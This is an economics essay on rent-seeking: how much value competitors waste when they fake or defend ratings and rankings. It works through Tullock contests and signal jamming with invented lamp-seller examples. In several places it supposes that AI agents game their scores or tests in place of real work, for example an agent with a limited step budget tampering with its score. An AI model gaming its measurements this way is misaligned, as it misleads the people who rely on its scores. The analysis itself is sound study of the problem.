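# Wasted effort when competing AI agents tamper with and defend shared measurements

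## What is lost when agents fight over a measurement

A shared measurement is a score, ranking, record or signal on which several parties' payoffs depend, such as a product rating, search result or exam mark. Anyone whose income depends on it can either improve what it measures or try to change only the measurement. Since the 1960s economists have studied what is lost when people compete for existing wealth instead of producing more, mostly under the name of rent-seeking. The same question now arises about how much of the value at stake software agents use up when they compete for scores and rankings.

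Suppose Ruth and Owen sell desk lamps on the same online marketplace, which ranks products by customer rating. Ruth's lamp is better and ranks first. A ten-day sale is about to start, and first place will bring $1,000 more profit during it than second place. That $1,000 is the prize they compete for. Owen pays a small firm $300 to write five-star reviews of his lamp, which puts it in first place on the first day of the sale. Ruth pays an investigator $200 to trace the fake reviews and send the evidence to the marketplace. By the second morning, the marketplace has deleted them, and the ranking is the same as before the sale. Together, the sellers are $500 poorer. The review writers and the investigator now have that money, but their working time is lost, and they could have spent it on something that somebody wanted.

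Owen's purchase is tampering because he spent resources to change a measurement without changing the thing it is meant to measure. Ruth's purchase is defence, which means spending to keep a measurement accurate or to protect one's own reading from others. If she had bought fake reviews of her own to win her place back, that would also have been tampering, whatever her motive. The order would have been correct, but both ratings would have been false. Owen and Ruth are in a contest, which is a competition where nobody gets their spending back, including the winner.

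Owen could also have sabotaged Ruth by posting one-star reviews of her lamp. Sabotage means lowering a rival's reading or output instead of raising one's own. Hotels are a probable real example. Skift (2012) reported that researchers at Yale, Dartmouth and USC had found evidence of hotel owners posting fake reviews to raise their own ratings, and perhaps also negative reviews of nearby competitors. Hillman and Long (2017) point out in *Rent Seeking* that sabotage benefits everyone who competes against the victim, including those who took no part in it. If Owen and Ruth are the only sellers, Owen keeps the whole gain. With fifty sellers, he shares it with forty-eight others, so praising his own lamp should gain him more for the same effort.

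### Tullock's argument about theft

Society lost something over the lamps, even though somebody was always going to earn that $1,000. Economists once overlooked this kind of loss when they studied monopoly. They counted only the sales that a monopolist's high price prevented, and treated the extra money that the remaining customers paid as a transfer, in which one side's loss equals the other's gain. Studies from 1954 and 1960 that used this method put the American loss from monopoly at 0.07 and 0.01 percent of gross national product. In his 1967 article *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft*, reprinted by Springer in 2008, the American economist Gordon Tullock complained that some younger colleagues were concluding from such figures that monopolies and tariffs hardly mattered.

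Tullock asked how the monopolist had gained its monopoly. His later paper *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept* (Tullock, 2003) describes a firm that can spend $99 to drive out its competitors and then earn a monopoly profit of $100. If the outcome is certain, the firm spends the $99. Its accounts show a profit of $1, so a statistician who uses profits to measure the harm of monopoly will find almost none.

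Theft illustrates the loss without any price theory. Suppose a burglar takes $500 in cash from a house. The burglar gains what the household loses, so the transfer itself sums to zero. But the burglar has also bought tools and spent several evenings watching the street, and the household had fitted locks and an alarm. Tullock argued that prospective thieves and prospective victims both make such investments, which are a real loss because the labour and metal had other uses. Hillman and Long stress that the loss comes before the theft, while nobody yet knows which of many thieves will succeed, so the total must include the efforts of the unsuccessful ones. By the same reasoning, it must also include the locks on houses that no burglar ever tries.

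The *American Economic Review* rejected Tullock's paper as wrong, and its referee advised him to cut the part about theft before submitting it elsewhere. Two more journals rejected it before the *Western Economic Journal* accepted it and put "Theft" in the title.

First place in the ranking corresponds to the cash in the burglary example. Its move from Ruth to Owen and back cost nothing in itself. The loss was the $300 and the $200 spent on tampering and defense, which correspond to the burglar's evenings and the householder's locks.

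### Resources, decisions and bystanders

Fighting over a measurement differs from theft in one respect, because other people use the measurement to make decisions, such as which lamp to buy. *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation* (Posner, 1974) gives the example of a thief who takes three radios and drops one on the way out. Two radios have changed hands, and the broken one is a loss on top of the resources spent on stealing and on guarding against thieves. When parties fight over a measurement, this additional loss is usually a bad decision by someone who relied on it.

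The most visible loss is the resources spent, including what the operator of the measurement spends to defend it. Amazon, for example, spent more than $500 million and employed more than 8,000 people in 2019 to reduce fraud and abuse on its platform, according to an article carried by the American Association for Physician Leadership.

Decisions get worse while a measurement is distorted, and sometimes after the distortion is gone. *Misinformation and Mistrust*, a study of fake reviews on Amazon, describes two ways this happens. Fake ratings draw buyers towards worse products, and buyers who know that fakes exist also discount honest ratings and so pass over good products. This mistrust can cost Ruth sales even on a day when every review on the page is genuine. *Biases in online reputation systems* (Sterner, 2026), a survey of the empirical research, also lists both distorted information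 and eroded trust, with market failure as a possible result. The harm from misinformation depends heavily on how quickly the fakes are removed. The research behind the Amazon figures found that the company deleted about 40 percent of the fake reviews tracked, but took more than 100 days on average to do it, far longer than the one day in Ruth's example.

The fight can also harm bystanders, who neither compete for the prize nor rely on the measurement. In the lamp case, the marketplace's clean-up might also delete genuine reviews of another seller's kettle, and that seller would lose business despite having no part in the dispute.

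These losses can move in opposite directions. A stricter filter may protect buyers from bad decisions but increase the effort put into defence and remove more honest reviews. Measuring only one of these losses can therefore make a shift from one to another look like a reduction.

### Two ratios that do not share a scale

Researchers use two main ratios to measure the waste in such contests. The dissipation ratio is total spending on tampering and defence divided by the value of the prize. The externality ratio is the cost an activity imposes on others divided by the revenue it brings to those who do it.

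Both can be worked out for the lamps with a few more invented numbers. On Owen's day at the top, fifty buyers who would have chosen Ruth's lamp bought his instead. He made a profit of $2 on each, or $100 in total. Each buyer got a lamp worth $4 less to them, a total loss of $200. The clean-up cost honest sellers of other goods $400 in business. For simplicity, we assume the marketplace's own work cost nothing, and we leave out the $100 of profit that passed from Ruth to Owen.

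| | Amount | In the dissipation ratio | In the externality ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owen's fake reviews | $300 | yes | no |
| Ruth's investigator | $200 | yes | yes |
| Buyers with the worse lamp | $200 | no | yes |
| Honest sellers of other goods | $400 | no | yes |
| Sum of the items included | | $500 | $800 |
| Divided by | | $1,000 (the prize) | $100 (Owen's takings) |
| Ratio | | 0.5 | 8 |

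The 8 and the 0.5 describe the same day, but the 8 is not sixteen times as bad. Owen's own outlay counts only toward the dissipation ratio, the losses of buyers and bystanders count only toward the externality ratio, and the two denominators are largely unrelated.

The externality ratio can fall even as the harm grows. Suppose the marketplace had needed five days to delete the fakes. Owen would have taken in $500 and buyers would have lost $1,000, bringing the cost to others to $1,600. The harm would have doubled, but the externality ratio would have dropped from 8 to 3.2 because Owen's takings would have grown faster than the harm. The dissipation ratio would still be 0.5. Reiley and Rao estimate in *The Economics of Spam* that society loses $100 for every $1 of profit to a spammer. That is an externality ratio, so it does not mean that anybody spent a hundred times the value of a prize.

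### Equilibrium, and the agents that may or may not reach it

Predictions about how much contestants will spend usually start from a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own choice. Ruth and Owen both spending nothing is not an equilibrium, because Owen could then gain $700 by buying $300 of reviews and holding first place for the whole sale. Their actual choices are not an equilibrium either, because Owen would have kept his $300 if he had known that Ruth would hire the investigator.

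Experimenters have studied contests of this general kind with people and with two kinds of software agent. A reinforcement learning agent is a program that learns by trial and error. It takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that brought more reward. It typically starts with little or no knowledge of its task, and its behavior is not guaranteed to settle at an equilibrium. A language-model agent is a language model (a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce more of it) that acts over many steps with tools such as a command shell, a browser or a message board. Before its first round, it has already learned a good deal of what people have written about rankings, reviews and cheating.

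Either sort of agent could take the place of Owen or Ruth. The resources would then be computing time, model fees, and steps the agent could have used for its real task. Tullock's argument still applies, because these resources also have other uses. Cheap labour does not by itself determine how much is wasted. If the price of a convincing fake review falls to a tenth, Owen can keep the saving or buy ten times as many reviews, depending on what he expects Ruth to do.

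### When spending is not waste

Some of the money people spend to improve their ranking is useful. If Owen had spent his $300 on a better switch, he would have climbed because his lamp had improved, and the spending would have been neither tampering nor defence. Tollison (2012), in *The economic theory of rent seeking*, makes the same distinction between profit-seeking, which creates value, and rent-seeking, which uses up resources to capture a transfer. He also doubts that private rivalry, without a government behind it, is wasteful on the whole. Siblings who compete for an inheritance look after their parents, for example, and children who dream of professional basketball get exercise. This argument fits fake reviews badly, since it is hard to see what side benefit they have. It is stronger where the spending is partly useful.

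Spending on defence often produces something useful as well. Suppose Ruth's investigator phones real customers to check which reviews are genuine and learns that the lamp's cord frays, so Ruth fixes the cord. Part of the $200 has then gone toward improving the lamp, and only the rest should count toward the dissipation ratio.

A ratio built from payments alone can also overstate what the contest consumed, because some payments only transfer value from one party to another. Tollison notes, without recommending bribery, that a bribe is technically a transfer. If a lobbyist takes an official to dinner, the value of the dinner to the official is subtracted from the social cost. If Owen had simply refunded customers who left five stars, most of his $300 would have gone to them, and the resource consumed would have been the time they spent writing reviews.

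A harder disagreement is whether the locks themselves are waste. Tollison describes an estimate by the economists Laband and Sophocleus, who added up American spending on things like locks, insurance, police and the military and concluded that it took almost half of gross national product in 1985. He objects that a lock is a productive purchase in a world with thieves, because property is worth more when it is safe. In his view, the lock is wasteful only to the extent that a feasible reform would free the resources for better use. The two sides are using different baselines. Compared with a marketplace where nobody fakes reviews, Ruth's $200 is pure loss, but with Owen in the marketplace, it was money well spent. The dissipation ratio uses the first baseline, so it measures the loss from tampering but gives little indication of how much of that loss a reformer could recover.

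Tampering may carry information. In *Oligopoly Competition in Fake Reviews* (Yasui and Yoshimoto, 2025), the amount of faking signals quality in the model. Buyers who expect manipulation and allow for it are therefore better off on average than they would be without any manipulation, but those who take ratings at face value lose. In *Misinformation and Mistrust*, products that can no longer stand out by their ratings face more pressure to compete, which is another partial gain. Neither effect recovers the hours spent making the fakes, though each could offset some of the loss.

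All of this assumes that someone can see the spending. We know the sums in the lamp case because they are invented. Hillman and Long observe that in real contests the resources people use are generally not visible, and that winners tend to credit their own effort and competence. Economists who wanted a figure for the loss have therefore relied on indirect estimates and mathematical models of contests.

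## How much of a prize contestants spend in theory

Economists usually model such a contest as a lottery, following a paper that Tullock published in 1980. Each dollar buys one ticket, and one ticket wins the prize, so a contestant's chance of winning is its share of total spending. If Owen spends $300 on moving the ranking and Ruth spends $200, Owen has a 60 percent chance of holding first place during the sale. What the money pays for makes no difference in this model, so a dollar spent on fake reviews counts the same as a dollar spent on getting them deleted.

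If a contestant spends x, the others together spend S, and the prize is worth V, the contestant's expected profit is V·x/(x+S) − x. Spending more raises this profit until V·S/(x+S)² = 1, where another dollar adds only a dollar to expected winnings. If n identical contestants all follow this rule, each spends V(n−1)/n², for a total of V(n−1)/n. *Optimal sequential contests* (Hinnosaar, 2024) gives the same derivation.

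Two equal rivals therefore each spend a quarter of the prize, or half of it together. Ruth and Owen would each spend $250 on their $1,000 prize and expect a profit of $250. Both would be better off if each spent $25, since the odds would still be even and each could expect a profit of $475. But if Ruth spent $25, Owen's best reply would be to spend about $133, which would give him an 84 percent chance of winning, so spending $25 each is not an equilibrium.

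### When anyone may join

Together, three contestants spend two-thirds of the prize, ten spend 90 percent and a hundred spend 99 percent, but each contestant spends less as their number grows. When ten sellers compete for a $1,000 prize, each spends $90 and expects a profit of $10.

*Free entry and efficient rent seeking* attributes to the economist Corcoran the idea that, under free entry, bidders join a contest until they can expect no more from it than from other investments. Suppose that joining takes $10 worth of work. Ten sellers will join, and an eleventh will stay out because it would expect to gain less than $10 from competing. The ten spend $900 on the contest and $100 on joining, which together equal the $1,000 prize. If joining takes $40 worth of work, five sellers join, and they spend $800 on the contest and $200 on joining, which is again $1,000.

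Only a high barrier to entry helps in this example. If joining cost $300, a second seller would stay out because it would expect only $250 from the contest, and the first would have the top place almost to itself. A $40 fee paid to the marketplace would be a transfer, so the waste would be $800 instead of $1,000.

Posner assumed that competition to become a monopolist drives the expected profit to zero, so that firms spend as much as the monopoly is worth. The waste can then be estimated from the size of the prize, without observing any spending. Posner applied this method to the 1954 study of American monopoly, which he took to show a loss of at most 0.1 percent of gross national product from lost sales. He estimated the total loss at about 3.4 percent, or some $40 billion a year at the time. He did not trust this figure, because the 1954 study had relied on recorded profits, which are misleading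 for the reason shown in Tullock's $99 example.

Posner's result also depends on his assumption that the cost of becoming a monopolist is constant. His firms spend until the last dollar adds one dollar of expected value, but that alone doesn't mean they spend the whole prize. Ruth and Owen follow the same rule and waste only half of the prize, because their earlier dollars added more. Against Ruth's $250, Owen's first $50 raises his chance of winning from zero to 17 percent, which is worth $167 to him. His last $50 is worth only $56. For a contest between two or three parties, Posner's method would overstate the waste unless their spending were more decisive than it is in a lottery.

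### When the biggest spender always wins

In the lottery, a seller who spends twice as much as the only rival wins 67 percent of the time. A real ranking may be more or less sensitive to spending. Tullock allowed for this by raising each side's spending to a power R, the decisiveness of the contest. A seller who spends x against a rival who spends y then wins with probability x^R/(x^R + y^R). The ordinary lottery has R = 1. Spending twice as much as the rival wins 80 percent of the time when R = 2 and 59 percent when R = 0.5.

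Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994) solve the two-player case in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*. When R is at most 2, each rival spends VR/4. The dissipation ratio is R/2, which is a quarter of the prize at R = 0.5 and the whole prize at R = 2. For higher values, the same formula gives more than the prize, such as 150 percent of it at R = 3. Tullock thought a good deal about these cases and, according to *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (2026), found them "intellectually fascinating" but of little practical help.

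Baye and colleagues show that these cases are not equilibria. A contestant who expected to lose money would do better to spend nothing, so in equilibrium nobody's expected profit can be below zero. The contestants' expected profits add up to the prize minus their expected total spending, so total spending cannot exceed the prize on average.

The easiest case to understand above R = 2 is the extreme one, where the highest spender always wins. Economists call this an all-pay auction. No fixed pair of amounts is stable. If Ruth spends $400, Owen will spend $401, and they will keep outbidding each other until one of them prefers to spend nothing, at which point the other can cut back to a dollar. In equilibrium, each picks a random amount between $0 and $1,000, with every amount equally likely. If Owen does this and Ruth spends $300, she wins 30 percent of the time, so she breaks even on average.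 The same is true of any other amount in that range. Each spends $500 on average, so together they spend an average of $1,000, the full value of the prize. In half of such auctions, they spend more than that.

So a ranking that reliably puts the biggest spender first attracts the most spending, and noise reduces it. At R = 0.5, the contestants' total spending never exceeds half of the prize, however many join. *Free entry and efficient rent seeking* therefore claims that entry drives profits to zero only for values of R between 1 and 2. But the remaining half of the prize still attracts a very large number of contestants, and their small entry costs can add up to consume it. Noise also does harm if it makes the ranking respond less to real improvements in the lamps.

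Contestants can together spend the full value of the prize even if none of them chooses a budget at random. In *Search Contests* (2026), contestants pay for one random draw after another and stop at the first that is good enough. This resembles a software agent that generates many versions of a product description and submits the one that scores best. With N contestants, a cost of c per draw and a prize of W, each contestant makes W/(Nc) draws on average, so their average total cost is W. Two agents that pay $1 per attempt for a $1,000 prize would make an average of 500 attempts each. If the price of an attempt fell to 10 cents, they would average 5,000 each and spend the same amount.

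### An attacker against a defender

The contestants so far all want the same prize and use the same resources per unit of effort. But a marketplace that defends its ratings against Owen does not want first place for itself, and checking a review may take far more or far fewer resources than writing one.

Let x be the attacker's effort and y the defender's, and suppose the attacker succeeds with probability p = x/(x+y). Success is worth V to the attacker, who gives up a for each unit of effort. A safe measurement is worth L to the defender, who gives up b for each unit. The attacker stops adding effort where V·y/(x+y)² = a, and the defender where L·x/(x+y)² = b. Dividing the first equation by the second gives x/y = (V/a)/(L/b), so the odds depend on how much effort each side could get by spending its whole stake. The attacker spends V·p(1−p) and the defender spends L·p(1−p).

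With V and L both set to 1, the results are:

| Attacker's unit cost | Defender's unit cost | Each side spends | Total | Tampering succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 91% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 9% |

If attack and defence both become ten times cheaper, total spending stays the same because both sides do ten times as much. If only attack becomes ten times cheaper, total spending falls by two-thirds, to about 0.17 of the prize. The attacker spends less but puts in more than three times the effort. The defender cuts back because each unit of defence does less good against more attack. The measurement is then wrong nine times out of ten, so anyone who watched only the spending would wrongly think that the problem was shrinking.

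Total spending is exactly the same when defence is cheaper as when tampering is cheaper, but with cheaper defence the measurement is nearly always right. A low dissipation ratio alone therefore does not show whether a measurement is secure or corrupted. The effect of language models on reviews would depend on whether they reduce the cost of faking a review more than the cost of detecting a fake one.

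The two sides can also have different stakes. *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking* (Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues, 2013) covers differences in strength and motivation, and adds a third, bargaining power, for rivals who can trade the prize afterwards. Suppose the defender's stake is ten times the attacker's, because many buyers rely on the ratings, and a unit of defence also costs ten times as much as a unit of attack. The odds are even again. Measured in units of the attacker's stake, the attacker spends 0.25 and the defender 2.5, for a total of 2.75. This is consistent with Baye and colleagues, whose ceiling applies to rivals who compete for the same prize. A small prize for a tamperer can therefore cause a large amount of waste in equilibrium.

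Defence also takes resources away from useful work. In *The attack-and-defense conflict with the gun-and-butter dilemma*, Chowdhury and Topolyan (2025) give each side a fixed stock of resources to divide between production and conflict. An attacker who wins takes everything the defender has produced. If both sides need the same resources for each unit of effort, their equations imply that the defender puts about 28 percent of its resources into defence, while the attacker uses an amount equal to about 17 percent of the defender's resources. The defender uses more because, if it loses, it would have lost those resources anyway. Together the two sides use an amount equal to 45 percent of the defender's resources to fight over the 72 percent that the defender turned into goods, which is a dissipation ratio of 0.62.

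In this model, an attacker with few resources puts them all into the attack and produces nothing. In one of Chowdhury and Topolyan's examples, an attacker with 1 unit of resources uses all of it to attack, a defender with 8 units uses 2 to defend, and the attack succeeds a third of the time. A software agent with a limited number of steps has a similar choice between doing its task and tampering with its score. If tampering could win it what its rivals had earned, an agent with few enough steps would do no real work.

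### Early movers and early leads

Sellers do not all choose their budgets at the same time, and some can see what others have already done. Hinnosaar studies contests in which contestants spend one after another, each knowing how much the earlier ones have spent. The table shows the share of the prize that contestants spend. The figures for sequential moves follow from the method in the 2018 version of Hinnosaar's paper.

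| Contestants | All at once | One after another |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.96 |

If three sellers compete for $1,000 in this way, the first spends $359, the second $263 and the third $167. The first seller spends heavily to discourage the other two. Those two spend less in total than if all three had moved at the same time, but the reduction is smaller than the first seller's extra spending, so overall spending rises. Moving first is still the best position, with an expected profit of $96, but each seller would have expected $111 if they had all moved at the same time.

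Five contestants who move in turn spend more in total than twenty-four who move at the same time. This removes an old difficulty with full dissipation, which seemed to require an unrealistically large number of contestants. Hinnosaar concludes that an organiser should reveal contestants' efforts when those efforts are useful, as in research, and hide them when they are wasteful. A live public leaderboard shows scores rather than budgets, but contestants may be able to infer each other's budgets from the scores.

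Repetition can work in the opposite direction. Suppose Ruth and Owen compete on up to three days, and the first to win two days gets the $1,000. On the first day they spend $328 between them. If the winner of that day also wins the second, they get the $1,000. If they lose it, they face an even third day with an expected profit of $250, so they have $750 at stake on the second day. The other seller has only $250 at stake, the expected profit from reaching the third day. The leader therefore spends $141 on the second day, the other seller spends $47, and the leader wins three times out of four. If the leader loses, each seller spends $250 on the third day. Over many such series, the average total is $641.

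That is more than the $500 spent in a single contest but still far less than the full prize. The seller who falls behind has little to gain from fighting on, so the leader can win by spending little. Economists call this the discouragement effect. Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* that it persists even in a very long series, where there is always time to catch up. In both best-of-K series and the tug-of-war, which ends when one side is a set number of victories ahead, total spending stays below a limit that is less than the value of the prize, however long the contest becomes.

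The reason is that early wins never lose their value. In both formats, only the number of wins on each side matters, not their order, so a lucky start counts as much as a late win. Deng and colleagues compare this with a contest that goes to the first side to win K battles in a row. There, a single defeat wipes out the lead, so the weaker side keeps trying, and spending approaches the full prize as K grows. The same happens in a long tug-of-war if chance sometimes resets the score to zero. In general, they show that contestants spend nearly the full prize only if each side comes close to losing at some point before the contest ends.

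Rule changes could have a similar effect on a shared measurement. A marketplace that revises its ranking formula every few weeks may catch many tampering methods, but it may also erase the leader's advantage and give everyone else a reason to start competing again. If so, the revisions would protect the ranking but lead contestants to spend more on it.

### Rising costs and weakened rivals

These totals assume that every unit of effort costs the same. For a lottery in which cost rises with a power γ of effort, *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026) gives a dissipation ratio of (1/γ)(n−1)/n. With γ = 2, doubling the effort quadruples the cost. Two rivals then waste a quarter of the prize, and even an unlimited crowd wastes only half. In the paper's own model, where spending signals quality, a large crowd still wastes the whole prize. Rising costs are plausible for a person who tires while writing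 fake reviews, but less so for software, whose thousandth review costs about as much as its first.

Rising costs can also make the ratio depend on the size of the prize. *Success functions in large contests* (Azrieli and Chambers, 2024) models a very large number of contestants whose performance is partly luck, with a prize for everyone above a cutoff. With γ = 2, doubling the prize doubles the dissipation ratio, at least until some contestants would rather stay out. In a lottery with constant costs, the ratio is the same whether the prize is $10 or $10 million. Where costs rise, a small-stakes trial would underestimate the waste in a large-stakes contest.

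Spending may also weaken the rival directly, as sabotage does. In *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*, total spending rises as long as this effect is moderate. Once the effect is strong enough, the contestants start to choose their spending at random, and the total falls.

### Where the assumptions fail for software agents

Most of these models fix the number of contestants in advance and assume that everyone knows it. Deng, Gafni and colleagues (2021) acknowledge this in *From Monopoly to Competition*, a study of organisers who compete for contestants, and add that total spending is generally higher when contestants know how many rivals they face. When the contestants are AI agents, the number is hard even to define, because one owner can run a thousand copies of an agent, and a rival may not be able to tell whether it faces a thousand competitors or one.

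Splitting money across several accounts makes no difference in the ordinary lottery, since ten accounts with $25 each hold as many tickets as one account with $250. When R is below 1, splitting is a large advantage. At R = 0.5, an account's weight is the square root of its spending, so one account with $100 has a weight of 10, while four accounts with $25 each have a combined weight of 20. The noise that keeps waste down among separate contestants therefore also lets one contestant gain by posing as several, unless each extra account costs enough to make this unprofitable.

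The order of moves is also uncertain. In Hinnosaar's model, contestants arrive on a known schedule, and each chooses its effort once and cannot take it back. Later arrivals always see the total effort so far, and he notes that the conclusions would change if they saw it only some of the time. An agent that can adjust its effort every few seconds is neither an early mover nor a late one, and its initial effort won't discourage rivals who expect it to stop when they respond.

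A more basic assumption is that contestants value what they don't spend. Ruth stops at $250 because she can use the next dollar elsewhere. An agent with an allowance of 500 steps may have no use for leftover steps, and its owner pays for them. It could keep working on its score until the allowance ran out, even for a negligible gain. Its spending would then depend on the allowance and hardly at all on the prize. The proof that average total spending cannot exceed the prize would no longer apply, because it holds only if contestants would rather spend nothing than make a loss.

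Finally, the formulas describe equilibria, not how contestants reach them. People in laboratory contests often overbid, and agents that learn by trial and error may be far from an equilibrium for a long time. Contestants could also spend less than the equilibrium amount. If Ruth and Owen met in a new sale every week, each might keep to the $25 that both prefer, for fear that the other would spend more the next week.

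## Theory of signals that everyone expects to be manipulated

In a Tullock contest, a fixed rule turns spending into a chance of winning, whether or not anyone believes the ranking. Real buyers, by contrast, can react. If they know that lamp sellers pad their ratings, they will mark every rating down. In theory, sellers keep padding their ratings even when it no longer fools anybody.

### Nobody is fooled and everybody still pays

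Suppose a lamp's rating out of 100 is its true quality plus m points the seller has added with fake reviews. Each point in buyers' estimate of the lamp's quality is worth w to the seller. Adding m points costs cm²/2, so each further point costs more than the one before. Buyers cannot see m, but they expect some padding and subtract it. Whatever amount they subtract, one more fake point still raises their estimate by a point. The seller therefore keeps adding points until the next one would cost as much as it brings in, which happens when cm = w, or m = w/c. Buyers who understand this subtract w/c and arrive at the true quality. The seller has spent w²/(2c) and gained nothing.

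With w at $100 and c at $50, Ruth and Owen each add two points, at a cost of $100 each. If Owen alone stopped, he would save $100, but buyers would still take two points off his rating, which would cost him $200. Both sellers would be better off if neither faked anything. But buyers would then stop subtracting points, and either seller could gain $100 by starting again.

Economists call it signal jamming when people manipulate a signal that everyone expects them to manipulate. Bengt Holmström introduced the idea in a model of careers, where employers judge a manager's ability by results. Managers work harder to look able, and employers allow for the extra effort, which does at least produce something. *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrected some mathematical errors in the model and found that its results stayed qualitatively the same.

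In the version by Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, it destroys value. A company's managers can raise this year's profit at the expense of next year's, for example by cutting customer service. Investors cannot see how much of the profit came from this. If r is the discount rate, managers who ignore the current share price give up no more than 1 + r dollars next year for a dollar now. Managers who sell a fraction π of their shares each year go further. They stop only when the last dollar costs

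(1 + r)/(1 − π) × (1 + πα/r),

where α is the weight that investors give to current earnings when they forecast future ones. If r and π are both 10 percent and α is 0.5, managers give up $1.83 next year for the last dollar this year, instead of $1.10. Investors expect this and still value the company correctly.

Stein argued, against many economists, that managers who want a high share price have a reason to inflate earnings even if nobody can systematically fool the market. He described managers as trapped, as in a prisoner's dilemma, because investors will subtract the usual inflation whether or not it is there. So even if users read a measurement correctly, that is no evidence that tampering has stopped.

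Share prices tend to rise when companies announce new investments. Stein also warned against taking this as indirect evidence that managers were not holding investment back, as some economists had. If managers accept only projects that return at least 83 percent, investors have good reason to welcome each one. The waste is in the projects that managers turned down, which do not appear in the accounts.

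The pressure to tamper is weaker when a measurement is less informative, because people rely on it less. A start-up's current earnings hardly predict its future, so α is close to zero, and the last dollar costs $1.22 in the same example.

In the lamp model, the loss falls if tampering becomes more expensive. Doubling c halves the loss, and halving w cuts it to a quarter. If language models made fake reviews ten times cheaper, each seller would add 20 points instead of two and spend $1,000 instead of $100. In a Tullock contest, the same change would not affect total spending.

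*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) studies predictions that people react to, and its agents also respond in proportion to 1/c. The predictor needs more data when the response is strong. If L measures how strongly the data shift when the prediction rule changes, the predictor needs 1/(1−L)² times as much data, which is 4 times as much when L is 0.5 and 100 times as much when L is 0.9. The paper's guarantees hold only if L is below 1.

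The signal-jamming model also assumes that buyers know w and c. If the cost of faking falls to a tenth of its previous level and buyers still subtract two points, every rating is 18 points too high until they adjust. Buyers who face AI agents may often make this error, since each new AI model can change the cost.

### When some sellers are better at faking

So far, every seller has had the same cost, so subtracting the same amount from every rating corrects them all. Now suppose Ruth, who has never bought a review, has a c of $100, while Owen has a c of $20. Ruth adds one point and Owen adds five. Buyers know that sellers add three points on average, so they subtract three from each rating.

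| | True quality | Points added | Rating | Buyers' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 82 | 1 | 83 | 80 |
| Owen | 79 | 5 | 84 | 81 |

Buyers are right about the average, but they misjudge which lamp is better because they cannot tell whether a high rating comes from a good lamp or a skilled faker. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) shows that as the stakes rise or manipulation gets easier, people's behaviour reveals more about their gaming ability and less about what they would have done without the incentive.

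Lower stakes have the opposite effect. If each rating point were worth only $50, Owen would add 2.5 points and Ruth half a point, and Ruth would rank first again. Their combined spending would also drop from $300 to $75.

*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) works out how much weight a marketplace should give to such ratings when its designer wants allocations to match true quality. The weight is how much the designer's allocation rises for each extra point of the rating. In the paper's main example, quality and gaming ability vary equally and are unrelated. The errors and spending below follow from the paper's formulas, with each error shown as a share of the error the designer would make by ignoring the ratings.

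| Weight on the rating | Average squared error | Spending on tampering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignore it) | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.59 (most accurate) | 0.29 | 35 |
| 0.68 (designer keeps readjusting) | 0.32 | 47 |
| 1 (take it at face value) | 1.00 | 100 |

A designer who takes the ratings at face value does no better than one who ignores them, even after correcting for average inflation. A designer who keeps re-estimating the weight from new data ends up at 0.68, the weight that best fits the data it produces. A slightly lower weight improves accuracy, because a small step away from the best fit barely changes the error, while the drop in tampering immediately improves the data. At 0.59, the allocations are about 9 percent more accurate by this measure, and sellers spend a quarter less.

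The lower weight is hard to maintain. Once tampering has fallen, the ratings are more reliable, and the designer would prefer a weight of 0.74. Raising it would bring the tampering back. A single large marketplace might keep the weight low anyway, but a bank that gives credit scores less weight than their reliability justifies will lose business to other banks. Frankel and Kartik therefore suggest that maintaining the lower weight could require government intervention.

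*Muddled Information* shows that letting more observers see people's behaviour can reduce what the existing observers learn from it. If a second marketplace also began ranking lamps by the same ratings, doubling what each point was worth, Owen would add ten points and Ruth two. The ratings would become less reliable for the first marketplace, even though it had changed nothing.

AI agents that run on the same language model may be about equally good at gaming a score. Their scores could then remain a fair guide to quality, even though all of them wasted effort on gaming. But sharing a language model may also make the agents nearly equal in quality. In Frankel and Kartik's model, how well scores reflect quality depends on how much gaming ability varies relative to quality, so small differences in budget or in willingness to cheat could determine how such agents rank.

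The effect of faking also depends on whether the best fakers have the best products. If they do, the signal may still rank the products correctly. Frankel and Kartik find the opposite plausible for fake reviews, since a seller who buys them may also cut corners on the product. Their argument for giving the signal less weight can fail if the designer values gaming ability itself. An employer of software agents might value it if the agents that find flaws in their tests are also the better programmers.

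### Signals that inform because they are expensive

In other cases, the spending is what makes the signal informative. The American economist Michael Spence described job applicants who use costly schooling to prove their ability. Similarly, suppose a light bulb seller keeps a display lit in the shop window and spends $1 to replace each bulb that burns out. Buyers know how many hours the display has been lit but not how many bulbs it used. A bulb that lasts twice as long halves the cost of the same display, so sellers of good bulbs can afford to keep their displays lit longer. The display doesn't improve the bulbs on sale, so it counts as tampering, even though buyers end up with the right belief about their quality.

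A seller earns $100 if buyers believe its bulbs last 100 hours, and $60 if they believe the bulbs last 60 hours. In equilibrium, each seller loses exactly half of this reward to the bulbs it burns. The seller of 100-hour bulbs gives 5,000 hours of light, which uses 50 bulbs at $1 each and leaves $50. The seller of 60-hour bulbs gives 1,800 hours, which uses 30 bulbs and leaves $30. If the second seller gave 5,000 hours to pass its bulbs off as 100-hour ones, it would burn about 83 bulbs and keep only about $17.

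In *How Wasteful is Signaling?*, Frankel and Kartik derive this share for a whole family of such cases. It depends on two numbers. The benefit elasticity, β, is the percentage by which the reward rises when others think someone is 1 percent better. The strain elasticity, σ, is the percentage by which the same signal gets cheaper for someone who really is 1 percent better. The share of the reward that signalling burns is

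β/(β + σ).

Both elasticities equal 1 for the bulbs, as in the standard textbook example, so the share is 50 percent. If doubling a bulb's life cut the cost of the display to a quarter, σ would be 2 and the share would fall to a third.

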